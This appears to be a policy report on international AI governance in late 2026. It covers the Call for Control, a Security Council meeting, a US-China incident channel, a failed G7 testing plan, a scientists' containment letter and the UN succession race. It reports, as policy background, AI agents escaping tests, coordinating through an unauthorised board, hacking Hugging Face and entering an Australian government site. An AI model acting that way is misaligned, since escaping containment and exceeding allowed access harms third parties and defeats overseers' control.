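In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). Anthropic's models had also reached external computers during tests. Twenty-two leaders signed the Call for Control on 21 September, citing such incidents as one reason.

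They also cited warnings from scientists and executives that AI could develop faster than anyone could manage its risks. Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre told the news outlet VG that the concerns of people at AI companies had prompted the initiative, according to A News. Amodei had published his essay on slowing AI development nine days earlier.

### What the leaders asked for

The leaders addressed each of their three requests to a different group:

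1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
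3. UN members should build on existing international mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The request for "mandatory" testing was addressed to companies, which can promise to test their own models but cannot oblige competitors to do the same. Some government would have to pass a law. The signatories did not say whether they meant national laws or rules from the new institution. The EU's AI Act already requires developers to test the most powerful models, so for von der Leyen much of this request was existing law.

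Only the request to UN members concerns an agency, and nearly every part of it is ambiguous. It sets no deadline for exploring the idea and doesn't say who should do so. A government that wanted no new institution could support the UN's panel and Dialogue, or the network of national testing institutes, and say it was building on existing mechanisms as promised.

The signatories left open whether the institution's standards would be rules that bind its members or guidelines that developers may ignore. That choice also affects verification, because testers would check models against those standards. They also did not say whether the institution would have its own inspectors. The vague wording probably made it easier for both cautious and ambitious governments to sign.

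The least developed part of the Call is its proposal that states meet when a model crosses a capability threshold. The Call sets no thresholds, and it does not say who would decide that a model had crossed one or what states could do once they met.

Suppose a developer in California finds in an internal test that its new model can break into well-defended networks without human help. The United States has not joined the institution. The developer tells the American testing institute, which keeps the result secret. The institution's members have agreed to meet when this happens, but they don't know that it has.

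Sharing incident reports, as requested, would not solve this problem, because a model can cross a threshold in a test without causing an incident. The institution would also need a rule requiring developers or governments to report test results, and a way to learn about models in countries that have not joined.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, and the comparison fits the tasks of setting standards and enabling verification fairly well. The meeting of states roughly corresponds to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which takes up a case when inspectors report a breach. However, a developer whose model crossed a capability threshold might not have broken any rule. The institution's tasks do not include an equivalent of the IAEA's help with peaceful uses, since the signatories put access to expertise in their request to governments instead. They did not ask for a power to halt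 development, which the IAEA also lacks.

Signing the Call is, by itself, qualified support for an IAEA-style agency. Støre's comparison suggests he wanted more than a study, but A News' account of the comparison does not mention inspectors.

Guterres welcomed the Call on the day it launched and urged member states to explore an institution with the same three tasks, according to WAM (2026). In 2023 he had asked for a UN entity with a monitoring role, without specifying the kind of monitoring, and he did not repeat the request at the Security Council in 2025. His 2026 statement was more specific because it included verification.

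In the same statement, he welcomed the Scientific Panel's brief on loss of human control and encouraged experts from frontier developers and AI safety institutes to work with the panel. Their help could partly make up for the panel's lack of access to company data, but only as far as the companies allowed.

### Who signed

The 22 leaders who signed at launch came from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The table groups the signatories by region. Their names come from the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland.

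| Region | Signatories at launch |
|---|---|
| European Union | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain; the president of the European Commission |
| Rest of Europe | Iceland, Moldova and Norway |
| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, Kazakhstan and Singapore |
| Middle East | Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | Kenya and South Africa |
| North America | Canada |

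The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list (Hindustan Times, 2026), and neither was Russia, so none of the Security Council's five permanent members had signed. Japan, India and all of Latin America, including Brazil, were also missing. The statement remained open to other leaders, so a country's absence at launch does not show that its government refused. It is unclear which leaders have signed since.

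The Call marked a change in position for some signatories. In July the European Commission had supported the UN's panel, which only assesses evidence, but now its president, Ursula von der Leyen, wanted states to explore verification. Denmark had asked the Security Council in 2025 for a "cohesive" framework without specifying an institution. Von der Leyen's signature does not commit the EU's members, and only eight of the 27 had signed through their own leaders.

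The signatories had some of the expertise an agency would need. Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore were five of the ten founding members of the network of safety institutes, so they could contribute testers and common methods. They had much less of the computing power an agency would inspect, most of which was in the United States and China.

They could still use access to their markets as leverage. If they all required the institution's tests before a company could sell a frontier model to their citizens, American and Chinese developers would have a commercial reason to submit models. Developers would have less reason to submit models they kept for their own use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came out of a test, not a product on sale.

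### Trump's answer

Trump addressed the General Assembly on 22 September, the day after the launch. He said the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as quoted in Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He said he would not "stifle growth" of AI, which he said would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. He also said the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would stay ahead.

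He also mocked warnings that AI could "kill us all", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He said the government would watch the technology closely through the Department of Justice, using existing law enforcement powers where necessary. Prosecutors usually act after someone has caused harm, whereas the Call asked for tests before release. Trump's own executive order in June had invited developers to submit models for such tests voluntarily.

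In the same speech Trump proposed replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", because he thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. OpenAI's 2023 plan had used "superintelligence" only for future systems far beyond human ability. When American officials rejected control of superintelligence in September 2026, they meant AI in general.

Trump's speech was out of step with the session, at least judging by how much attention other governments paid to AI. The Center on International Cooperation reported that speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate, up from five statements four years earlier. Many of those speakers were concerned with access to AI as well as control over it, so the count does not measure support for an agency.

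### The Security Council meeting

France held the Security Council presidency in September 2026 and called a meeting on AI and international security for the 23rd. The Center on International Cooperation describes it as the Council's first meeting to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. In 2023, Russia had said that nobody had shown a clear link between AI and threats to peace.

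Four people from outside government briefed the Council: Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face. Global Times had reported that two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot, were also expected to speak (*China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*), but Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the meeting names only the four. The Council therefore heard warnings from two of the main American frontier developers but none from their Chinese competitors.

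The table shows what each main speaker supported, according to press reports and, for Britain, the text of the speech.

| Speaker | Functions supported | View of a new international body |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Incident reporting; licensing | Did not specify who would issue licences |
| Altman | Standards; incident reporting | None requested |
| Amodei | Standards; testing; verification; incident reporting | None requested |
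| Delangue | Incident reporting | None requested |
| France | Rules made within the UN; safeguards | Wanted a global governance "mechanism" |
| Britain | Testing; global standards | None mentioned |
| United States | Sharing best practices; testing at home | Opposed |
| China | Emergency response; coordination of rules and standards | Wanted a widely agreed "framework" |
| Russia | Talks between governments, by consensus | Left control of AI to each state |

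#### The four briefers

Bengio called the dangers "real and imminent" and said that no country could contain them alone. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that he warned of catastrophic misuse, the concentration of power, and loss of control over AI systems. He asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way to report incidents, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.

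Without a shared definition of an incident, countries' reports cannot show whether incidents are becoming more common, because one country might count only attacks that cause damage while another counts every escape from a test.

*UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio also called for licensing frontier AI. A licensing body could refuse a licence, so this was the strongest power any of the four briefers requested. National governments could issue the licences, as Altman suggested to the US Senate in 2023, or an international agency could. Bengio co-chairs the Scientific Panel, which may not prescribe policy, so he was presumably giving his own view on this point.

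Altman told the Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". He asked for common standards for measuring the capabilities and risks of frontier models, and a fast, accurate system for reporting and classifying incidents. He also wanted secure channels for governments, technical experts and critical infrastructure operators to warn each other about new weaknesses.

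He recalled that rival countries had sometimes come together "in the face of a powerful new technology". He seemed to be referring to nuclear weapons, but the reports of his speech contain no mention of the IAEA or of the US-led forum he had proposed in July. He said companies should build a system only with strong evidence that they could align it with human intentions, monitor it and keep it safe. It is unclear from the reports who would judge that evidence. If each company judged its own evidence, his condition would add little to what developers had promised at Seoul.

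According to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026), Amodei suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons; evaluation systems that keep up with the technology; and common global standards for testing whether people could misuse a model or lose control of it. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) adds that he asked for stronger verification and international reporting of serious incidents.

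His example of a narrow agreement suited an American audience, because Trump had offered in 2025 to lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with AI. Biological weapons are therefore one of the few subjects on which the United States might accept international verification. The convention already bans states from making such weapons by any means, so a new ban would be most useful if it also required developers to stop their models from helping to make them.

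In the published accounts, neither Altman nor Amodei asked for an agency, although both chief executives asked for work that an agency could do. Amodei came closer to asking for one because he wanted verification. But Xinhua described systems that would allow states to assess frontier models. States can check each other without an agency, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited their missiles.

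Delangue, the only briefer whose company had been attacked, said that Hugging Face was the first company to publicly disclose a cyberattack by autonomous agents, and asked for stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents. According to dpa-AFX, he thought the biggest risk was unequal access to powerful AI, rather than the AI itself, because unequal access could favour attackers over defenders and give a handful of companies and countries power that others lacked. He also objected to arguments based on fear and science-fiction imagery.

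In his account of the attack, Hugging Face defended itself with a Chinese model because it had fewer restrictions than similar American ones, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. An agency that made every developer block hacking requests could have left the company without this defence. The case suggests that an agency would need to let trusted defenders use abilities that it restricted for the public. It does not show that open access makes everyone safer, because an attacker might find the same model just as useful.

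All four briefers asked for better reporting or disclosure of incidents, as the leaders who signed the Call had done. While the Council met, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and accessed non-public files. Other governments learned of the incident in public, three months after it happened. With a shared reporting system, they could have checked their own websites much sooner.

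#### The permanent members

The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting and said that people's ability to understand, assess and control AI had to keep pace with its capabilities. He urged countries to write rules together within the UN. According to Xinhua's Chinese text, he also asked for stronger "safeguards". The text uses the Chinese term normally used for the IAEA's system, though that may have been the translator's choice.

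Barrot wanted a global mechanism for governing AI. This went beyond France's statement to the Council a year earlier, which had named only the UN's panel and Dialogue as institutions. But he did not explicitly ask for outside verification, so France's position remained qualified.

Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the Council that the technology's founders were right to warn governments not to leave safety to them. In the text published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, he asked for rigorous testing of frontier models and for governments to be able to see what companies were doing. He also wanted stronger defences, because even well-tested models could be misused.

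Miliband said Britain would put AI at the centre of its 2027 G20 presidency and work towards a "single set of global principles and standards". At the same forum a year earlier, Lammy had talked mainly about resilience, so Britain was now asking for more internationally. The G20 includes the United States, China, India, Japan and Brazil, none of which had signed the Call at launch. But the G20 has no inspectors or permanent secretariat, and Miliband did not propose an institution to apply the standards.

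Michael Kratsios spoke for the United States and repeated Trump's rejection of a "globalist scheme". He said that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator" and that dialogue at the UN could not be allowed to drift towards global governance. He told other governments that American representatives would legislate for the American people and that "you should do the same for your people".

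The Call's signatories wanted to explore an institution weaker than a regulator able to give orders to companies. But Kratsios also rejected "new global governance structures", which would include this weaker institution.

Kratsios also made an argument that American officials had seldom used before, that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand." He concluded that the UN should help countries share best practices and build their own expertise. His argument is a fair objection to writing detailed international rules immediately, but it does not justify his government's opposition in February to appointing the UN's Scientific Panel, which governments created to help them understand AI. National parliaments also need that understanding before passing the domestic laws Kratsios recommended.

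He said the United States had worked with frontier developers on testing and set up clearinghouses where organisations could coordinate on fixing software weaknesses. He did not claim that AI needed no oversight. Altman's secure channels would do something similar to the clearinghouses across borders, without requiring a global regulator. The US refusal therefore ruled out an outside body with authority over the companies, but still allowed some of what they had requested.

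China's ambassador, Fu Cong, attacked what he called a "quest for digital hegemony" by certain major powers, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He said AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. He also said technology giants should submit to legal regulation and public oversight, but did not say this oversight should be international.

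According to Xinhua, Fu said in his speech that he wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance. He called for better emergency response and cross-border cooperation, coordination between countries' rules and technical standards, and a widely agreed global framework soon. He also invited more countries to join WAICO. An emergency system would need quick reports from the country where an incident began, which is more than China's main texts had clearly accepted. But Fu also defended each country's right to choose its own AI technologies, and the published accounts of his speech do not mention inspection or verification.

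Russia's deputy ambassador accepted that humans must keep control of AI but said that each state should decide how. He wanted any dialogue to be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus, which would allow one objection to block a decision. Russia's position had hardly changed since 2023.

#### The elected members

Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia, three of the Council's ten elected members, had signed the Call two days earlier. Greece and Panama, which had asked in 2025 for new mechanisms and for independent audits of AI, did not sign at launch. dpa-AFX reported that many countries thought international institutions should have a role in governing AI, but it quoted only the United States and China.

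Any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a resolution, and the United States had just rejected the idea of an institution, so even a large majority of elected members could not have created one through the Council. Supporters would have to use the General Assembly, where no country has a veto, or negotiate a treaty among willing states.

### The US-China incident channel

Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September, the day after the Council meeting. Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Before the meeting, officials had discussed a notification system for AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, Arab News reported.

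On 25 September the United States announced a channel for such incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The United States called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term. Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the term, and its statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

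What counts as an incident matters more than the disagreement over the name. An American official might report an agent that broke into a Chinese power company but not one that escaped a test and was caught before it did any damage. A Chinese official might do the same. The notification system officials had discussed would cover only incidents that reached the level of national security, and each government would probably have to judge for itself which ones did.

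The Center on International Cooperation called the result a "narrow" deal. The channel could partly perform one function of an agency, collecting incident reports, and the dialogue brings two governments together. Neither gives anyone the right to test a model or inspect a data centre. If the United States doubted a Chinese report, it could ask questions through the channel but could not send an inspector to check the report.

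Both bilateral and wider channels have nuclear precedents. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of accidents that might lead to nuclear war. The agreement was outside the IAEA and required neither country to admit inspectors. After Chernobyl in 1986, states adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them, with the IAEA passing on the information. The channel between the United States and China is closer to the 1971 agreement.

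A two-member channel also leaves out most of the countries an incident might affect. It would not have required anyone to tell Australia that an American company's agent had entered an Australian government website. Australia would need its own agreement with the United States, or a wider system like the one it asked for when it signed the Call.

The channel fits Trump's rejection of global governance because the United States agreed to it directly with one other country and gave no power to an international body. Still, the administration had conceded that it needed information about AI incidents from its main rival and would have to share some in return. Supporters of an agency could use the dialogue to propose mutual checks on the information each side shares. The two governments were due to hold their next exchange by November.

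## After the call: October to December 2026

Governments mostly kept their September positions through the autumn. The United States signed an accord with its own companies and continued to reject any international regulator. A French plan for joint testing by the G7 countries failed for lack of American support. Supporters of stronger oversight became more specific. Singapore proposed a UN convention, and about 400 scientists asked for an international body to deal with AI systems that escape from tests.

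### The White House accord

On 29 September, a week after Trump rejected a "globalist scheme" at the General Assembly, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord, according to an India Narrative report carried by IANS, asks each company to maintain four layers of oversight: internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee that tracks repairs. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no duty the federal government could enforce.

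Suppose an auditor finds that a company's test computers, which should have no outside connection, can reach the internet. The auditor tells the company, and the board committee monitors the repair. If the company delays the repair for six months, it has broken a promise but no federal rule. By contrast, a breach found by an IAEA inspector could go to the Security Council.

The accord still overlaps with the Call for Control in asking companies to accept evaluation by independent experts. The administration evidently did not object to outsiders checking an American developer, as long as the developer agreed and no international body was in charge. India Narrative argued that Washington would depend on the companies' assurances until it could assess advanced models itself. That somewhat understates the government's capacity, since its testing institute already had agreements to examine models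 from most of the signatories before release, though those agreements are also voluntary.

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their correspondence and gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition. The definition could matter more than the name, because a law on "superintelligence" in Trump's broad sense would cover all AI software, including spam filters.

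### Trump and Xi in Shenzhen

Trump repeated his refusal on 19 November, when he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). He described AI as "almost completely good" but said governments had to manage its "bad elements" very carefully.

The same day, he told NBC that he and Xi Jinping thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He added that they "didn't get into the definition". His two statements are compatible if each government applies the guardrails to its own developers. But neither country will have promised anything the other could check until the two leaders define "minimum".

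Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a more definite account the next day. He told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in any major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Such an agreement would go considerably further than Xi's 2024 statement with Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons.

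The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer and does not mention military operations. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Even Bessent's version gives armed forces wide discretion, because a commander could approve an attack and then let an AI system choose the targets, and neither account describes a way to check compliance.

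Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. To enforce that rule, officials have to find out who is renting the computers. An agency that tracked large training runs would need the same information.

### Has the US-China dialogue met?

China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that China and the United States had held a first dialogue on AI that month, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments later announced a regular dialogue and an incident channel, with the next exchange due in November.

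It is unclear whether officials held a separate session in November. In a speech early that month, Bessent said the two countries were still setting up the channel and that he expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen. Neither Xinhua's account of that meeting nor Bessent's remarks to CNBC mention a session of the dialogue. The two governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the November exchange.

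The channel's usefulness also depends on details that neither government had published by mid-November. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the text defined an "incident" and who would answer at each end. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if AI agents got into one country's sensitive infrastructure, the other country would have to convince it that nobody had ordered an attack. Trade officials might not know what their own country's developers were testing, so a channel staffed by them would be of little help in that case.

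Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more freedom to approve talks. But Chan considered an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### France's proposal to the G7

At two ministerial meetings in September and October, Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for digital technologies, asked the other G7 countries to form a high-level group whose members would test advanced AI models and share information about risks and incidents. She later told the French Senate that the effort had failed, according to UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026), which relayed a report by Politico Europe.

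Le Hénanff said Washington wanted to take its own approach. It was not ready to join a statement with the other six countries and asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment. A White House official, speaking anonymously to Politico, called the French proposal a vaguely defined framework and said the administration worried about unnecessary bureaucracy. The official pointed instead to Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which was meant to bring government and industry together to speed up innovation and the safe release of models.

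The complaint about vagueness has some merit. It is unclear from the published descriptions whether the group would have tested models itself or compared national institutes' results, or how it would have obtained the models. But ministers could have settled those points in negotiations.

The worry about bureaucracy is harder to reconcile with Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices with China. The administration was willing to discuss testing with its main rival but would not join a standing group of allies to do some of it. This may be because either country can end a bilateral exchange at any time, whereas a standing group tends to acquire staff and a work programme that are hard to abandon.

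The French group would have performed two of an agency's middle functions, testing models and collecting incident reports, for seven governments. It was a limited version of the idea, with few members and no stated right of access to models, but it went further than the G7 leaders had at Évian in June. If Le Hénanff's account is right, Britain, Italy and Japan were also prepared to back a joint statement, although none of them had signed the Call for Control at its launch.

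As G7 president, France published a summary in its own name after a virtual meeting of technology ministers on 20 October. The summary mentioned considering closer coordination on identifying risks, sharing incident data and creating a separate high-level group. Such a summary does not commit the other governments.

Le Hénanff planned to return to the talks in December, the last month of France's G7 presidency. She also said that France would promote the work in Europe through its AI evaluation institute, INESIA, and its public computer science institute, Inria. The United States, which had turned down France's proposal, would take over the presidency in 2027 and control the agenda.

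### The European Commission and Britain

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Reuters on 9 October that the AI Act was enough to address risks from rogue AI systems. Less than three weeks earlier, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had signed the Call for Control, which asks states to explore a new institution to address much the same risks.

The two statements do not have to conflict. Virkkunen may have meant only that the EU needed no further law of its own, and she could still have wanted other countries to adopt similar rules. But the Act offers little protection against the kind of incident that prompted the Call, because the Commission cannot send inspectors into a Californian data centre where a developer is testing an unreleased model. An agent that escaped from such a test could attack a hospital in Spain. The Commission's position remained qualified, and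 von der Leyen's signature was the main evidence that it wanted anything beyond its own law.

Britain's main opportunity will come in 2027, when it holds the G20 presidency. Ed Miliband wanted to use the presidency to pursue common AI standards. Britain takes over from the United States, which was due to host the G20 leaders in Miami in December 2026. The country holding the presidency sets the agenda, but the G20 works by consensus, so Trump could block any text he regarded as globalist regulation.

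The Financial Stability Board, to which Mark Carney had compared Altman's AI forum, is an encouraging precedent. G20 leaders created it in 2009 at a summit that Britain hosted. A similar body for AI could include both the United States and China. But the G20 leaders were dealing with a financial crisis that had already hurt nearly all their countries.

### The scientists' letter of 13 October

About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter on 13 October about AI models with advanced hacking abilities. They called for an international body to set industry-wide containment standards and keep a register of significant security incidents, according to *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, which relayed Reuters. They wanted the register to become public eventually.

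The signatories wanted developers to run frontier models at first on "air-gapped" computers, which have no connection to outside networks. They also wanted independent oversight, and argued that voluntary commitments such as the White House accord were not enough. They said developers and testers should adopt strict containment immediately, while governments worked on a more formal system.

Their proposal covers less ground than the Call for Control but addresses the summer's incidents more directly. OpenAI's agents could not have reached Hugging Face from computers with no route to the internet. A containment rule is also easier to verify than most rules about AI, because an inspector can check whether a test computer has a network connection without first defining "safety".

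Air-gapping has limits, which may be why the scientists asked for it only at first. A company cannot sell a model that outsiders can't reach, so it must eventually connect the model and rely on other protections. Tests on sealed computers may also miss what an agent would do on the real internet. A register records incidents only after they happen. According to Biometric Update, Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University argued in a paper of 16 November that releasing a sufficiently capable model changes the threat before anyone commits an offence or has an incident to report. He wanted developers to notify a regulator confidentially before releasing such a model. Combined with the scientists' register, this would help when developers cross thresholds in secret, a problem the Call left open.

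Report's article includes no government or company response to the letter. It does include Virkkunen's remark, but she made it four days before the letter was published.

### Singapore's convention and Guterres's deadline

By then, Singapore had made a more formal proposal than any other signatory of the Call. At the General Assembly on 26 September, its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. A framework convention is a treaty that sets general aims and leaves detailed duties to later agreements, as the UN's climate convention did.

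Balakrishnan pointed to existing organisations, the International Telecommunication Union for technical standards and the IAEA for verification. He acknowledged that countries do not trust one another on AI and suggested starting with scientific work on comparable tests and cross-border incident reporting. Singapore thus backed verification in principle but put it at a later stage. Under this report's definitions, that is a qualified position, though it is closer to an endorsement than the Call's promise to "explore".

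Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators from many parties, supported Singapore's plan. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed the network's declaration urging the General Assembly to pass a resolution starting negotiations. The signatories argue that countries without large AI developers also need a say, because they are using foreign models in public services and critical infrastructure. Individual legislators cannot commit their governments, but most countries would need a parliamentary vote to ratify a convention. Singapore's plan does not specify whether one country would accept another's test results, or whether an international body would have its own enforcement powers.

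Guterres added a deadline at an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, when he asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent and credible oversight. He suggested they could start with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for that oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The article, by AFP, described international regulation as "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China were competing for the lead.

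He went into more detail at the Security Council the next day. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that he wanted common baselines for frontier AI and common methods to "evaluate and verify risks". He also said that people trusted aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments had held the makers to account, and that AI companies should meet the same standard.

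In those speeches Guterres did not repeat his 2023 request for a new agency or say who would provide the oversight. Verifying a risk is also a smaller task than verifying compliance. A group of national testers could confirm that a model helps people attack a power grid, but an inspector needs access to the company to check whether it has kept a promise. Guterres's request was therefore still qualified, although it now had a date and an explicit role for testing.

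A deadline of November 2027 would fall about six months after the Global Dialogue's second session in May and during the General Assembly session that reviews the Global Digital Compact. Governments could negotiate at both sessions. The General Assembly also scheduled an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December 2026, to build political support for the May session. Informal plenaries do not adopt resolutions, but supporters of a convention could use this one to find out which governments would vote for a convention.

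### The race to succeed Guterres

Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and in early December nobody knew who would replace him. The Security Council had spent months trying to agree on a candidate for the General Assembly to approve. Guterres said in Barbados that he would advise his successor that controlling AI properly was necessary for "humanity to maintain control of our world".

A candidate needs at least nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no opposition from a permanent member, according to Infokava's *UN Security Council fails for 10th time to pick Guterres successor*. In the tenth informal poll, on 30 November, no candidate met both conditions. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who heads the UN's trade and development body, had 11 votes in favour, but two permanent members opposed her. Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, had eight, with one permanent member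 against her. Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett, Guyana's UN ambassador, also had eight, with two permanent members against her.

Among the leading candidates for Secretary-General, Grynspan comes from Costa Rica, which helped lead the talks that created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, and Nusseibeh comes from the Emirates, which signed the Call for Control. A Secretary-General does not take instructions from any government, so these records do not show what either candidate would do.

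Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, was also a candidate. In an interview that RIA Novosti published on 7 July, the last day of the Geneva dialogue, he said he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance. He thought algorithms were so complex that it was almost impossible to keep track of what was happening in Russia, China and the United States, let alone treat it all as one thing and claim to manage it. He wanted a practical approach with some common criteria, and cooperation with leading companies to obtain "certain minimum guarantees", much as the IAEA works with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation.

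RIA Novosti's headline says that Grossi opposed global control of AI, which goes a little further than his quoted words. The common criteria and minimum guarantees he mentioned sound like the beginnings of a standard, but he did not say who would check whether a company had given the guarantees. His objection, like Jaishankar's, is weaker against a body limited to frontier AI. Still, the head of the IAEA did not offer his own agency as the answer, which is unlikely to please supporters of an IAEA for AI.

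Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October that an AI equivalent of the IAEA was unlikely. His reason was that secrecy, the huge number of users and the mixture of civilian and military uses made verification almost impossible technically. His view is consistent with Russia's opposition to supranational oversight since 2023, though he was not stating official policy.

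Two other candidates were more willing to regulate. One was Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat nominated by Tonga. On 16 September AFP reported her call for AI rules like those for nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). In the Lithuanian text of the interview, Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), she warned that AI would make a third world war more dangerous, said that the United States and China had to reach an understanding on the technology, and called herself a very good friend of Trump. But the interview does not describe an agency or inspectors, so her nuclear comparison could mean anything from a treaty between two rivals to the full system of safeguards.

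Olara Otunnu, a former Ugandan ambassador to the UN, promised to work for a "special body" to oversee the UN's own work on AI, according to TASS's *UN secretary-general candidate proposes creating special body on AI*. The body might draw up safety and governance frameworks, but he did not suggest it would inspect anyone. Both A-Baki and Otunnu were far behind in the tenth poll.

The contenders have a reason to be careful about AI, because one who promised to build an international inspectorate would risk an American veto, and probably a Russian one.

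The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, said the Council wanted a decision before the end of the year but might need "contingency plans", according to *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general*, an Associated Press article published by WPXI. Some diplomats expected one of the UN's under-secretaries-general to act as caretaker if there was no decision by then. A caretaker could keep the panel and the Dialogue running but would have little authority to press governments for the framework Guterres wanted by November 2027.
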